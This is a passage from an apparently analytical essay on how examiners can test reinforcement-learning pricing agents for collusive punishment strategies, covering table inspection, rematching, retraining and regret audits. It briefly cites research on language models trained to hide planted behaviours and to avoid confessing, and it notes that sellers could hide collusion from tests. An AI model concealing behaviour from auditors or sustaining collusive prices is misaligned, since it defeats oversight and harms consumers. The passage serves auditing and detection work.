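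However, two controls are too few to estimate recall well. If a detector catches all n positive controls, the 95 percent lower bound on its recall is 0.05 to the power 1/n. For two out of two, that is 22 percent, and a negative finding from a detector with 22 percent recall would reduce a 20 percent prior that the strategy is present only to about 16 percent. Raising the lower bound to 90 percent requires 29 catches in a row.

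Positive controls can also reveal that a test misses most of the effect it is meant to detect. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) checked whether language models had seen a public test's questions during training by comparing their accuracy on the original questions and on reworded versions. As a positive control, they trained four models on some of the questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording, but it also rose by 19 points on unseen rewordings. The comparison therefore detected only about 6 points of the gain and missed an estimated 76 percent of it. Without the controls, readers could have greatly overestimated how strongly the lack of a gap showed that a model had not seen the questions.

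A method that finds most planted strategies may still miss many learned ones. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, trained the models not to confess, and had an AI investigator look for the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 58 percent of runs. The rate was above 80 percent for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. For models that had learned from example conversations, the tool helped only modestly, and hardly at all after the stronger form of training against confession. The behaviours were the same, so much of the difference came from how they were planted.

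Strategies that agents learn for themselves may not resemble programmed ones, because a programmer writes a punishment rule as a simple threshold, while reinforcement learning may spread one across many situations in a form that nobody chose. Testing detectors on real cases would avoid this problem, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that deception researchers have no real cases they can label with confidence. They also argue that a model trained to deceive may have learned only a reflex. Pricing researchers have a similar problem, because the agents in the 2020 study are still disputed and cannot yet serve as positive or negative controls.

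### Frozen policies, learning processes and groups

An examiner also has to say whether the claim covers only the agent's current policy or also what it might learn later. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit their claim to frozen policies, so it no longer applies once the agent starts learning again. When Calvano and colleagues gave their trained agents new partners and let them continue learning, the gain in profit fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. Even if an examiner had correctly found no coordination strategy in the agents' policies at the time of the switch, the agents could have developed one later.

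A claim about the learning process covers every agent it might produce. The rule of three works well for such a claim because an examiner can repeat the training 300 times with different random seeds, and the runs are independent. If no run produces a strategy, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than about 1 percent of runs would, in that market and with those settings. If the examiner's method misses some strategies, the bound rises to about 1.1 percent at 90 percent recall and about 4.4 percent at 22 percent recall.

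To show that a group of agents has no coordination strategy, researchers must test those agents together. Two agents may compete normally against every scripted rival and still keep prices high with each other, because one may have learned a rule that responds only to prices the other tends to set.

The swap-regret audits that *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops are narrower still. They test one run of a seller's algorithm, not the algorithm itself, so a pass applies only to the prices the seller has already charged. Under the error rates in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), the audit has a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, of passing a seller whose regret is within the permitted level and of failing one whose data suggest at least twice that level. Sellers in between get no guarantee. A pass also depends on what the auditor knows about costs.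 In the 2025 paper's simulations, Q-learning sellers with high prices failed when the auditor had a close estimate of their costs, but passed when the auditor allowed for much higher costs, at which the same prices would have been competitive.

### Whether to demand proof at all

The best argument for demanding proof is that the seller chooses the agent. If a threat works, an outsider may never see it carried out, but the seller can pick a design simple enough to check, such as a small table or a policy with no information about rivals. A seller who chooses a large neural network makes the agent harder for everyone else to examine, so it seems fair that the seller should bear that burden. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* defends mandatory audits on similar grounds, arguing that prohibiting algorithms that fail does the market no harm if every seller can feasibly use one that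 passes.

But a strict demand for proof would exclude many useful agents that do nothing wrong, and sellers could satisfy it with agents that obey the specification but keep prices high in a way its drafters overlooked. Firms also don't have to prove that their human managers would never retaliate against a rival. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a graded alternative for audits of AI companies. At its third level of assurance, auditors verify all the material parts of a company's safety case and monitor the company for years, and the conclusion counts as "highly likely to be true". The paper suggests that a stricter fourth level may be necessary for very high stakes, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

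The case against requiring strict proof is stronger for ordinary markets, because high prices are visible and an authority can return to an agent that it wrongly cleared. How much evidence is enough depends on how harmful each mistake is. Under Kaur's decision rule, if clearing a colluding agent is ten times as harmful as blocking an innocent one, the examiner should clear the agent once the odds of collusion are below one to ten. With a 20 percent prior and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the detector needs about 60 percent recall to reach that threshold. Six catches in a row on positive controls would support that level of recall. If clearing a colluding agent is a hundred times as harmful, the detector needs about 96 percent recall and some 75 catches in a row, on controls that resemble the strategies agents learn on their own.

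## Reading the complete policy of a small agent

The agents in the 2020 pricing market are small enough to read in full, because a frozen agent is a table with 225 rows. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of these agents, froze all 2,048 tables and checked whether punishment was keeping prices high. They concluded that the agents have no punishment mechanism. Their measurements are thorough, but some fit that conclusion better than others.

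Each pair trained for two million rounds, with a reset to random prices every 10,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues instead let each session run until both policies were stable. To check whether this difference mattered, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained five pairs under the original rule and repeated the whole audit on them.

The first test was the original one, in which one agent has to undercut the other for a single round. The rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. The average drop was 0.303, from a starting level of 1.775 to almost exactly the Nash price. In 98 percent of pairs, both agents then returned to their earlier behavior, which was a fixed pair of prices in 60 percent of pairs and a repeating cycle in the rest. The undercutting agent gained 0.035 in the round of the cut and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or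 92 percent.

So the pattern that Calvano and colleagues interpreted as punishment is real. The two teams disagree about what in the tables produces it.

### The same response to a price rise

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for one round. This raises the rival's profit. By the market's demand formula, a rival charging 1.78 earns about 0.40 when the other agent charges the monopoly price, compared with about 0.32 when both charge 1.78. Yet in 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its price, on average to about 1.51, before both agents returned to their old prices.

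Epivent and Lambin (2024) had already found this in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*. In their simulations, price wars followed price rises as well as price cuts. Some agents settled on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punished departures from them. A response that hurts both firms by keeping prices low is hard to describe as collusion, although it looks the same on a graph as a punishment that sustains high prices.

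The price-rise test rules out a strategy that reacts only to undercutting. It also counts against one kind of signalling, since an agent that responds to a one-round rise with a cut is not accepting an invitation to charge more. But it doesn't rule out a strategy that punishes any departure from the usual prices, up or down. Epivent and Lambin say that such behaviour is admissible in equilibrium, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree that a trigger rule may react to a rise. A strategy that also punishes rises gives a firm the same reason not to cut its price as one that punishes only cuts.

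### A rival that really does punish

If trained agents understood punishment, they might cooperate with a rival that uses it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore matched each agent with a scripted grim-trigger rival, which charges a cooperative price until somebody undercuts it and the Nash price from then on. They had to choose the starting prices carefully because, from a random start, the first price the rival observes usually counts as undercutting. The rival then charges the Nash price immediately, just like a rival that always charges it.

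Even when play started at the cooperative price, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77 percent) undercut the grim rival within four rounds. This triggered the permanent punishment, and they never cooperated again. In a wider set of matches against nine scripted rivals, the average collusion index was 0.155, compared with 0.67 when the same tables played their training partners. The index was only 0.22 against a rival that always charged the monopoly price.

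These matches show that the agents have no general ability to cooperate with a rival that would enforce cooperation. They show much less about whether the agents themselves punish. A grim-trigger rival behaves like a harmless one until somebody undercuts it, so an agent that remembers one round can't recognise the danger in advance. A frozen agent also can't learn from its losses, so if punishment ever deterred it, that happened during training, with a different rival.

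The starting price could matter too. An agent following its table holds its price steady only at the prices where its own pair settled, and these differed between pairs. If the grim rival's cooperative price was not the one an agent had learned to keep, the agent would have treated the first round as a departure and lowered its price, as it does after any other.

### Following every state to its end

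Two frozen tables determine all future play. Each pair of last prices leads to exactly one pair of next prices, and because there are only 225 possible pairs, play must eventually repeat itself. The fixed pair or cycle it settles into is called an attractor, and the pairs that lead there are the attractor's basin. A computer can trace play from all 225 pairs to an attractor instantly.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that 914 of the 1,024 pairs, or 89 percent, had a single attractor whose basin was the entire table. In those pairs, play returns to the same prices after any disturbance, such as an undercut or a price rise. To see how much of this comes from the table's small size alone, they ran the same analysis on 1,024 pairs of tables filled with random values.

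| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Average share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Forced undercuts followed by an exact return | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average rounds needed to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns to a collusion index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Even random tables return to their old prices 70 percent of the time, so a return alone is poor evidence of a learned strategy. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, and leads to higher prices.

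Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat this as their pivotal test. They argue that a pair of agents that returns to its long-run prices from any state, for any reason, behaves like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, and that a trigger rule would be more selective. Calvano and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2020, when play reached the long-run prices from every state in 92 percent of their sessions. They took this to mean that the agents had learned to resume cooperation after any disruption.

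A single attractor doesn't rule out a punishment strategy, because some punishment strategies also have only one. An example is win-stay, lose-shift in the two-price market, which den Boer and colleagues count as a collusive equilibrium when both agents play it. If one agent undercuts, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high price. If both start low, both go high in the next round. Every state leads to the high price within two rounds, so the pair has a single attractor even though it punishes undercutting. Other punishment strategies have several attractors. Two grim-trigger agents, for example, stay at the high price if they start there and end up at the low price from any other state.

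How the agents return to the old prices is more informative than the fact that they return. In the session that Calvano and colleagues mapped in detail, play from any other state first moved towards low, roughly equal prices and then climbed. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) maps agents trained in the same market, finds a central low-price state on the way back, and interprets it as a learned reward-punishment scheme. Random tables would not obviously produce that low-price stage, because a random table's next price would average about 1.70, the middle of the price range, whereas the trained rivals dropped to around 1.47. The comparison with random tables covered how often, how fast and where the pairs returned, but not how far prices fell on the way.

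### Low prices left over from training

The low prices might also be left over from early training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that as random exploration fades, the agents keep visiting the same few states, so the rest of the table gets little further training. They describe most rows away from the usual prices as effectively untrained. Calvano and colleagues view the same training method more favourably. They estimate that random exploration alone updates each cell about 20 times, which reduces the weight of its starting value to about 3 percent.

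Both descriptions can be right, because many of those updates happen early, when the rival is still choosing most of its prices at random. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that the best of the 15 prices against such a rival is about 1.58. An agent that reverts to what it learned early would therefore charge well below 1.78 after almost any disturbance, even if it never learned that a low price there discourages its present rival. This could explain why rises and cuts get the same response, but it would not easily explain an average drop to 1.47.

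Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran another experiment that suggests how strong these leftovers can be. They kept the training budget at two million rounds and increased the number of available prices, expecting coordination to weaken as the agents' experience was spread over more states. The average index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. With the two finest grids, the pairs were also almost identical to one another.

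They take this as support for their account, and it does show that coordination needs a well-explored table. But with 200 prices, a table has eight million cells, and an agent that updates one cell per round can reach at most a quarter of them in two million rounds. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, the best reply to a random rival. If the agents began with the same starting values as in the 2020 study, those on the finest grids were probably still charging the price they started with, which is above the Nash level but involves no coordination.

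Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also examined how each agent's price depends on its rival's. They compared the agent's responses in the 15 rows where its own last price was its usual one with the most profitable one-round replies. The rank correlation between the two averaged only 0.18 (1 means that two lists rise and fall together, and 0 means that they are unrelated), and it ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. In their view, a policy this irregular has no structure that an agent could use to threaten its rival.

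However, a punishment rule doesn't have to follow the best-reply curve. Calvano and colleagues found that the size of a forced price cut made little difference to the rival's response, and a flat response like that has a correlation near zero with the curve. The low correlation is stronger evidence against an innocent explanation than against punishment. If the agent were competing normally after something disturbed its usual prices, its responses would follow the curve closely.

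The hand-built punishers proved that a table of this size can hold a punishment rule. Drawn as coloured grids, their tables show clean bands, while the trained agents' tables show scattered specks. The trained agents clearly didn't learn the tidy rules a programmer would write, but an untidy table can still make undercutting unprofitable.

### Matching agents with strangers

Pairing an agent with a new partner separates what the agent has learned from what works only with its original partner. Calvano and colleagues did this in 2020 but let the agents keep learning, and the agents recovered much of their lost profit in less than a tenth of the original training time. The researchers concluded that coordination was almost completely specific to the pair.

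Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn ran the test in 2022 with learning switched off, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge. In a version of the market with 20 prices, agents whose training differed only in the random seed returned to Nash pricing on average when paired with each other. Eschenbaum and his co-authors attributed this to overfitting, meaning each agent had adapted too closely to the rival it had trained with.

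Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated this on a larger scale, with 2,000 random matchings of their frozen agents. The average collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4 percent of the new pairs priced below the Nash level. To test whether the new pairs failed only because the agents were used to different prices, the researchers also matched agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price. Their index was still only 0.138. The agents failed to coordinate because their responses away from the usual prices were incompatible with their new partners' responses.

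The collapse rules out a portable method of colluding, one that an agent could use on any rival. It also rules out a more innocent explanation, a fixed high price. An agent that always charged 1.78, whatever its rival did, would have kept doing so against a new rival, and the index would have stayed high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical study of Q-learning firms, calls one source of high prices "naive collusion" and proves that it is not an equilibrium unless the high price is already a Nash price in a single round. The rematched agents' prices depended on their partners' prices, which is part of what makes a rule a coordination strategy.

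Eschenbaum and his co-authors also found that high prices could survive a change of partner if each agent saw only its own last price. Such an agent never observes an undercut and so cannot punish one, which means that the threat of punishment could not have sustained the high prices that lasted in that experiment.

### The most profitable departure

A forced undercut tests only one of the many ways a rival could deviate. The rival could also undercut for three rounds, or undercut, wait and undercut again. Den Boer and colleagues checked every strategy against every other in a market with two prices, but with 15 prices there are too many pairs to check, because the number of pairs has 530 digits.

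Lopes de Moraes and De Losso avoided listing the strategies by using dynamic programming, which works out the best plan from the value of each state. Suppose that agent B's table is fixed and gives the price r(s) in state s. If agent A charges p in that state, it earns a profit that depends on p and r(s), and the next state is simply the pair (p, r(s)). The most that A can earn from state s onwards is therefore

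V(s) = max over p of [profit(p, r(s)) + 0.95 × V(p, r(s))].

Each of the 225 states has one such equation, and a computer can solve them all together exactly. The solution accounts for every plan A could follow, however long, and for all of B's reactions. Comparing it with what A earns by following its own table shows how much A gives up.

On average, A could have raised its discounted profit by 17.5 percent. The median gain was 16.2 percent and the largest was 93.7 percent. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents had nothing to gain. This was true of both agents in only one of the 1,024 pairs, so only that pair was strictly in equilibrium. Among the five pairs that trained under the original stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4 percent.

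This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that both agents were playing a best reply along their usual path in about half of their sessions, with an average loss of only 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two teams measured different things. The 2020 calculation, as they understand it, tests whether an agent could gain by changing one price and then going back to its own table. Calvano and colleagues call the result a best response, but they also describe solving a system of linear equations. This fits Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's interpretation, because choosing the best price in every later round would make the equations nonlinear.

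Small losses of this kind can add up to a large one. Calvano and colleagues report an average loss of 1.8 percent across all 225 states. With a discount factor of 0.95, a gain of that size in every round is worth 20 times a single gain, or 36 percent. A plan that achieves some of those gains could easily be worth 17.5 percent, even when no single change on the usual path is worth making.

It is less clear that any real rival would find such a plan. Consider a pair that has settled at 1.78, where each agent earns about 0.323 per round. Undercutting a partner that never reacted would raise this to 0.355, a gain of 10 percent. To gain 17.5 percent, an agent has to steer its partner into states where the partner's table happens to set even higher prices, and take advantage of those. That requires detailed knowledge of the partner's table, including rows that ordinary play never reaches. Lopes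 de Moraes and De Losso note that no learning agent computes the exact best plan.

The paper concludes that collusion survives "because deviation is never tried, not because it would not pay". This is convincing for these elaborate plans, but less so for simple undercuts, which the agents tried at random many times during training. By the end, they had learned not to undercut, and the forced test confirms that undercutting would have been unprofitable for 92 percent of pairs. The paper acknowledges this limit and does not deny that retaliation helps stabilise collusion against naive deviations.

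### Small agents with recognisable strategies

Other researchers have read small tables and found known strategies. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, simplified the market to whole-number prices from 0 to 5, with 60 simulated customers who buy from the cheapest seller. The Nash price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. Q-learning agents learned to punish price cuts, and the most successful played win-stay, lose-shift.

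Werner then froze the agents and had people play against them in a laboratory. In two-firm markets with one person and one agent, prices were about as high as in markets with two people, although results varied widely because people used different strategies. So frozen agents facing unfamiliar rivals don't always do worse than people would, at least in a market this simple.

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares Q-learning agents with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has only two actions. The table of an agent that remembers one round therefore has only four rows. Some agents learned win-stay, lose-shift, and others learned tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action. Others learned a strategy that the researchers had not seen described before and named "win-shift-lose-shift". It cooperates only after a round in which both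 players defected, so two agents that use it alternate between both cooperating and both defecting.

Their agents hardly ever learned grim trigger when each trained with a single partner, but it became common, and win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, when they trained in larger groups and changed partners. This makes it hard to generalise from the rematching tests. Agents that train with one partner may learn habits that suit only that partner, while agents that train with many have a reason to learn a punishment that works on all of them. An examiner who found no coordination strategy in agents trained with one partner would therefore know very little about agents trained with many.

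The 15-price agents may have learned a less clear-cut version of win-stay, lose-shift, spread across many more rows, or larger tables may lead to a different kind of behaviour. Even small cases can be untidy. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, more than half of the runs ended in pairs of strategies that were not in equilibrium.

### How close the audit comes to proof

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have a complete record of what each agent in the 1,024 pairs would do in any situation, which examiners of larger agents will rarely have. From this record they can prove that all but one of the pairs are out of equilibrium. They can also be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.5 percent of training runs with these settings would produce a pair in equilibrium. The evidence on the original stopping rule is much weaker, because finding the same result in five pairs out of five only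 supports the claim that it holds in more than about 55 percent of cases.

Reading the agents' complete policy tables has not proved that they have no coordination strategy. Most of the pairs meet the weaker definition of a reward-punishment scheme, which covers only one-round undercuts, but fail the stricter one, which covers every possible plan. Studying the tables further would not settle which definition to use, because supporters of either definition can already calculate any response from them. The weaker definition suits an examiner better, and under it most of these agents should not be cleared.

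Complete inspection could clear an agent whose policy ignores its rival, because such an agent cannot punish the rival. A policy ignores the rival if, for each of the agent's own last prices, it sets the same price in all 15 rows, whichever price the rival charged. Checking this takes 225 lookups and is conclusive. The trained agents mostly fail the check, since the forced undercut changed the rival's price in 1,013 pairs. In the other 11 pairs, the rival did not lower its price after that cut, but an examiner would still have to check other cuts and the other agent.

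The audit also covers only one market, with one demand formula, 15 prices, one discount factor and policies that no longer learn. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso state these limits, but still suggest that the agents do not fit well into legal categories that resemble an agreement, because they lack a contingent scheme. That may be true, but it depends on the stricter definition.

### Where complete inspection stops

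The number of states is m^(nk), where m is the number of prices, n is the number of firms and k is the number of rounds remembered. A computer can still easily go through every state in some larger versions of the 2020 market. Adding a third firm raises the number of states from 225 to 3,375, and adding a fourth raises it to 50,625. A market of two firms with 200 prices each has 40,000 states.

Memory is far more expensive. With two firms, 15 prices and eight rounds of memory, the number of states is

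15^(2 × 8) = 15¹⁶ ≈ 6.6 × 10¹⁸.

A computer that checked a billion states per second would need about 208 years. Eight rounds is a short memory for a pricing program, which might easily use a week of hourly prices.

An examiner can still check narrower claims completely. If the examiner starts from the usual prices and controls only one agent's price for eight rounds, there are 15⁸, or about 2.6 billion, possible price sequences, and a computer could try them all. This would show whether any departure from the usual prices brings a punishment within those eight rounds. It would miss a punishment that needs a ninth round or depends on how both firms had behaved beforehand.

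A neural network that takes in continuous prices has no finite list of states to check. The argument that play must eventually repeat also fails, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out, because it depends on a finite number of states. An examiner can still test such an agent with forced price changes, scripted rivals and new partners, but these tests cover only the situations the examiner chooses.

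## Testing a pricing agent from its inputs and behaviour

When an examiner can't read an agent's whole policy, the simplest check is to see what information the agent receives, because it can't react to something it never observes. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed a rule based on this idea in 2018. In a market as simple as the one Calvano and colleagues built, he would prohibit any algorithm that bases its price on a rival's past prices. A firm could still charge any price, but its algorithm could not reward or punish a rival for its past prices.

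Harrington did not recommend this ban for real markets. Honest firms also watch their rivals' prices, because their own most profitable price depends on those prices, and a ban would make it harder for firms to compete as well as to punish one another. The rule has a gap even in the simple market.

### Agents that punish themselves

In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) trained Q-learning agents that took only their own last price as input. The market resembled the 2020 one but had five prices instead of 15 and customers more sensitive to price differences. Each agent's table had only 25 cells, and none depended on the rival. Across 100 simulations, prices and profits still ended closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level.

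Courthoud then forced one agent to undercut the other. The rival did not detect the cut and kept its price the same. The agent that had undercut lowered its price further in the following rounds before returning to the old level, which Courthoud calls self-punishment. It earned more in the round of the cut but less in the rounds after, so the cut looked like a mistake.

The habit survives because agents explore so rarely late in training that they almost never experiment twice in a row. When an agent tries a price cut, it then goes back to following its own table, which lowers the price too far, and it learns that cutting loses money. It would have to experiment in two successive rounds to discover that it could profit by holding the first cut.

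Courthoud notes that this behaviour meets Harrington's definition of collusion, which requires a scheme that rewards a firm for keeping to the high price and punishes it for departing. But a coordination strategy has to respond to other agents or convey information to them, and these agents do neither. A firm that replaced its agent with one that held a lower price would face no retaliation. The high prices are spurious in the sense used by Calvano and colleagues in 2023, because each agent is missing a chance to earn more. The input check therefore rules out punishment of a rival but not high prices.

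A test of the agent's inputs also has to cover every input that a rival's price can affect, such as the agent's own sales, not just a column labelled "rival's price". *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) found that neural-network agents moved towards high prices even with a restricted view of competitors' prices.

### Retraining one agent against its rival

Courthoud's second proposal is to test whether a retrained agent can exploit its rival. After two agents have trained together, the examiner freezes one agent's policy and resets the other's exploration, so that the other goes back to trying random prices and learns again. If the retrained agent ends up earning more than before, Courthoud counts that as evidence of collusion.

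The retrained agent's profit rose both when the agents saw only their own prices and when they saw each other's. As a control, Courthoud retrained an agent against a rival that always charged the Nash price. The retrained agent went back to the Nash price and gained nothing.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated best replies, which show what a perfect learner would achieve in this test. In all but one of their pairs, at least one agent could gain, so an examiner who retrained both agents in turn would flag nearly every pair. An examiner who retrained only one agent per pair would miss about 6 percent of the pairs.

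However, a rise in profit does not show that the rival has a punishment rule. Suppose the frozen rival charges the monopoly price in the 2020 market whatever the other agent does. A retrained agent would learn to undercut it and raise its profit from 0.34 to 0.41 per round, and the test would indicate collusion. Courthoud's control does not cover this case, because its rival was already charging a competitive price.

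The test is even less reliable for showing that a strategy is absent, because it can miss the schemes that work best. If the frozen rival uses a grim trigger, the retrained agent's first random prices will set off the permanent punishment, and the agent can then earn at most 0.22 per round. An examiner looking for a rise in profit would clear the pair, although such a large fall should raise suspicion. If the rival is more forgiving, the agent may learn to go back to the high price, and its profit will return to its original level.

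Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, trained 1,000 Q-learning policies and calculated the best reply to each. Some policies kept profits high for both sides even against that reply, so a retrained rival would have had little reason to abandon the high price. Policies trained with UCB, a method that favours options whose returns are still uncertain, were often easier to exploit. Luo and colleagues found no credible threats in any of the pairs, so a policy can resist exploitation without the kind of punishment that economic theory requires.

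Courthoud concedes that retraining is impractical in a real market. While its agent experimented, the firm would lose money and every other firm would have to keep its algorithm fixed. Courthoud therefore tried a version that uses only one firm's records. For each situation and price, it takes the most recent profit and the situation that followed, and works out the best policy from these. When the agents were colluding, the new policy chose more competitive prices. But the profits were noisy, and for agents that saw each other's prices they were not significantly higher than before.

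This version needs records that firms are unlikely to have. Suppose an agent with 15 prices still sets a random price in 1 percent of rounds. From its usual situation, it will try any particular price about once in 1,500 rounds, or once in two months of hourly pricing. Recording what happens after two particular experiments in a row would take about 2.25 million rounds, or more than 250 years. A frozen agent never experiments, so if it and the other agent have settled on a fixed price, its records cover only one of the 3,375 cells in its table.

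### Neural-network agents that follow price rises

The tabular agents in the 2020 market usually cut their prices after a rival's price change, whether it was a rise or a cut. Banerjee (2023, revised May 2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, found that deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action with a neural network instead of a table, lowered their prices after a rival's cut but raised them after a rise.

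Banerjee trained 100 pairs of agents in the same market for a million rounds each, with 15 prices between 1.00 and 2.10. With exploration switched off, the average price was 1.646, which is 11.75 percent above the Nash price. The collusion index was 0.38, compared with 0.67 for the tabular agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained.

The agents did not receive raw prices. Banerjee summarised the last eight rounds with four variables:

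- the agent's own price level, in five bands
- the rival's price level, in the same five bands
- the rival's latest movement, which could be a sharp drop, a mild drop, no change, a mild rise or a sharp rise
- how long that movement had lasted, in three bands.

Together these give 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 375 states. In each state, the agent chooses one of six actions, which set its price four, three or one steps below the rival's last price, equal to it, or one or three steps above it. A step is about 0.079.

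Banerjee tested the agents by moving the rival's price up or down by two or three steps and holding it there for five rounds. The table compares the agents' average responses with those of a firm that maximises its profit in each round and does not try to coordinate. The last column follows from the market's demand formula, with the rival's price starting at 1.646.

| Change in the rival's price | Agents' response | Competitive firm's response |
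|---|---|---|
| Up three steps | +0.066 | +0.098 |
| Up two steps | +0.099 | +0.067 |
| Down two steps | −0.057 | −0.068 |
| Down three steps | −0.074 | −0.101 |

Banerjee interprets the agents' price cuts as punishment and their price rises as accommodation. But the competitive firm's prices move in the same directions by similar amounts, so the test doesn't distinguish punishment from ordinary competition. The agents' usual prices are better evidence, because a competitive firm facing a rival at 1.646 would charge about 1.55, and the agents don't make that profitable cut.

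The design of the agents also favours moving with the rival's price. Every action is relative to that price, so an agent that always matched its rival, or always undercut it by one step, would follow every rise and cut in full, though constant undercutting is hardly collusive. Banerjee's agents followed only part of the way, so they had learned something more complicated than a fixed action, but moving with the rival was still the easiest thing for them to learn. The tabular agents chose among absolute prices, so their design did not favour following in this way.

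The state variables matter for a similar reason. They record whether the rival's price rose or fell, so the agent treats all sharp drops between the same price bands alike if they have lasted equally long, whereas a tabular agent learns about each pair of prices separately. Banerjee built the framework to produce agents with a recognisable reward-punishment logic, which is reasonable for testing a remedy for collusion but makes the agents weak evidence of what a network would learn from raw prices. Frick's networks, which chose from a continuous range of prices, learned effective punishments in only a minority of cases.

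Although the agent uses a neural network, an examiner could write out its whole policy by feeding in every state. With 375 states and six actions, the network can produce only 2,250 different values, fewer than the 3,375 in the 2020 study's tables. To predict a long sequence of prices, the examiner would still have to track the eight rounds from which the simulator calculates each state.

Banerjee also forced undercuts, which is a better test of punishment. He started both agents from a history of equally high prices, between 1.71 and 1.94, and made one of them cut its price by three steps. Across 800 tests, the cut earned an average of 0.042 in the first round and cost 0.288 in discounted profit afterwards. Undercutting therefore lost money on average, as a reward-punishment scheme requires. However, the starting prices were all higher than the average price the agents settled at.

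In another experiment, Banerjee reduced the harm that punishment would do to a seller by adding an order book. Customers commit half of the market's demand for five rounds to a seller that prices at least three steps below the recent average, so a seller that undercuts can keep selling to them while its rival retaliates. New agents trained in this market charged an average of 1.565 instead of 1.646, which closed 47 percent of the gap to the Nash price. The order book was active in only 10 of the 100 final tests, so the sellers had learned different policies and were not just giving discounts to committed customers.

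This result fits the idea that the threat of punishment had kept prices up. However, the order book also made undercutting more profitable immediately, raising the first-round gain from 0.042 to 0.153. Banerjee treats that increase as the first round of protection from punishment, but the extra sales would also reward undercutting by a seller whose prices had never depended on the threat of punishment.

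### Measuring regret in a seller's records

A firm could hide its agent's collusive behaviour from tests that force price changes. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, by Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang, compares this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. It also quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their absence". The paper proposes auditing the prices a seller charged in the real market instead.

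Their audit measures calibrated regret, another name for swap regret. For each price that the seller used, the auditor finds the single replacement that would have added the most profit in those rounds, then adds up the gains and divides by the total number of rounds:

calibrated regret = (1/T) × Σₚ max over q of [profit from charging q in the rounds that used p − profit earned in those rounds].

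Here T is the number of rounds, p is a price the seller used and q is its replacement. The calculation keeps the rival's actual prices. Low regret means the seller was already close to its best reply, which counts as competitive under the audit.

Take the example market from the same paper. Each customer values the two sellers' products at random amounts between 0 and 1, independently, and buys whichever offers the bigger gain over its price, or neither. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.10 and seller 2 a cost of 0.20. In the refined version of the audit, which allows prices in steps of 0.05, they would charge 0.50 and 0.55 under competition. Suppose that they charge 0.60 and 0.65 in every round instead. Seller 1's alternatives are:

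| Seller 1's price | Sales per customer | Profit at a cost of 0.10 | Profit at a cost of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.439 | 0.1755 | 0.0878 |
| 0.55 | 0.389 | 0.1749 | 0.0972 |
| 0.60 | 0.339 | 0.1694 | 0.1016 |
| 0.65 | 0.289 | 0.1588 | 0.1011 |

At its true cost of 0.10, seller 1 would have earned 0.1755 by charging 0.50, so its regret is 0.1755 − 0.1694 = 0.0061 per round.

The auditor has to consider a separate replacement for each price because sellers may have private information about their customers. Suppose seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at less than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while seller 2 always charges 0.66. No single price would have earned seller 1 more, so a simpler audit that only compared its earnings with those from the best fixed price would pass seller 1. The calibrated audit detects that seller 1 could have earned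 more by replacing only the 0.66 with 0.60. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* proves that the simpler audit can also pass two sellers with high prices when neither has private information.

### Estimating sales at prices the seller rarely charged

A seller's records show what it sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at another price. The auditor estimates this from occasional random prices. Suppose seller 1 charged 0.50 with a probability of 2 percent in each of 10,000 rounds, and made 88 sales in the 200 or so rounds when that price came up. The auditor counts each of those sales 50 times, which gives 4,400 sales in 10,000 rounds, or 0.44 per customer. This is close to the true figure of 0.439, and the auditor needs no information about the rival to calculate it.

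The method needs the probability of each price as well as the price itself. The original audit also requires the seller to have some chance of charging every price in every round. A seller can meet this condition by adding random prices to its existing algorithm, but it will lose some profit. The refined audit drops the requirement and makes the worst assumption that the records allow about prices the seller never charged. Since sales don't rise when the price does, it assumes that sales at a missing price would have equaled sales at the next lower price in the records. If the records contain no lower price, it assumes that every customer would have bought.

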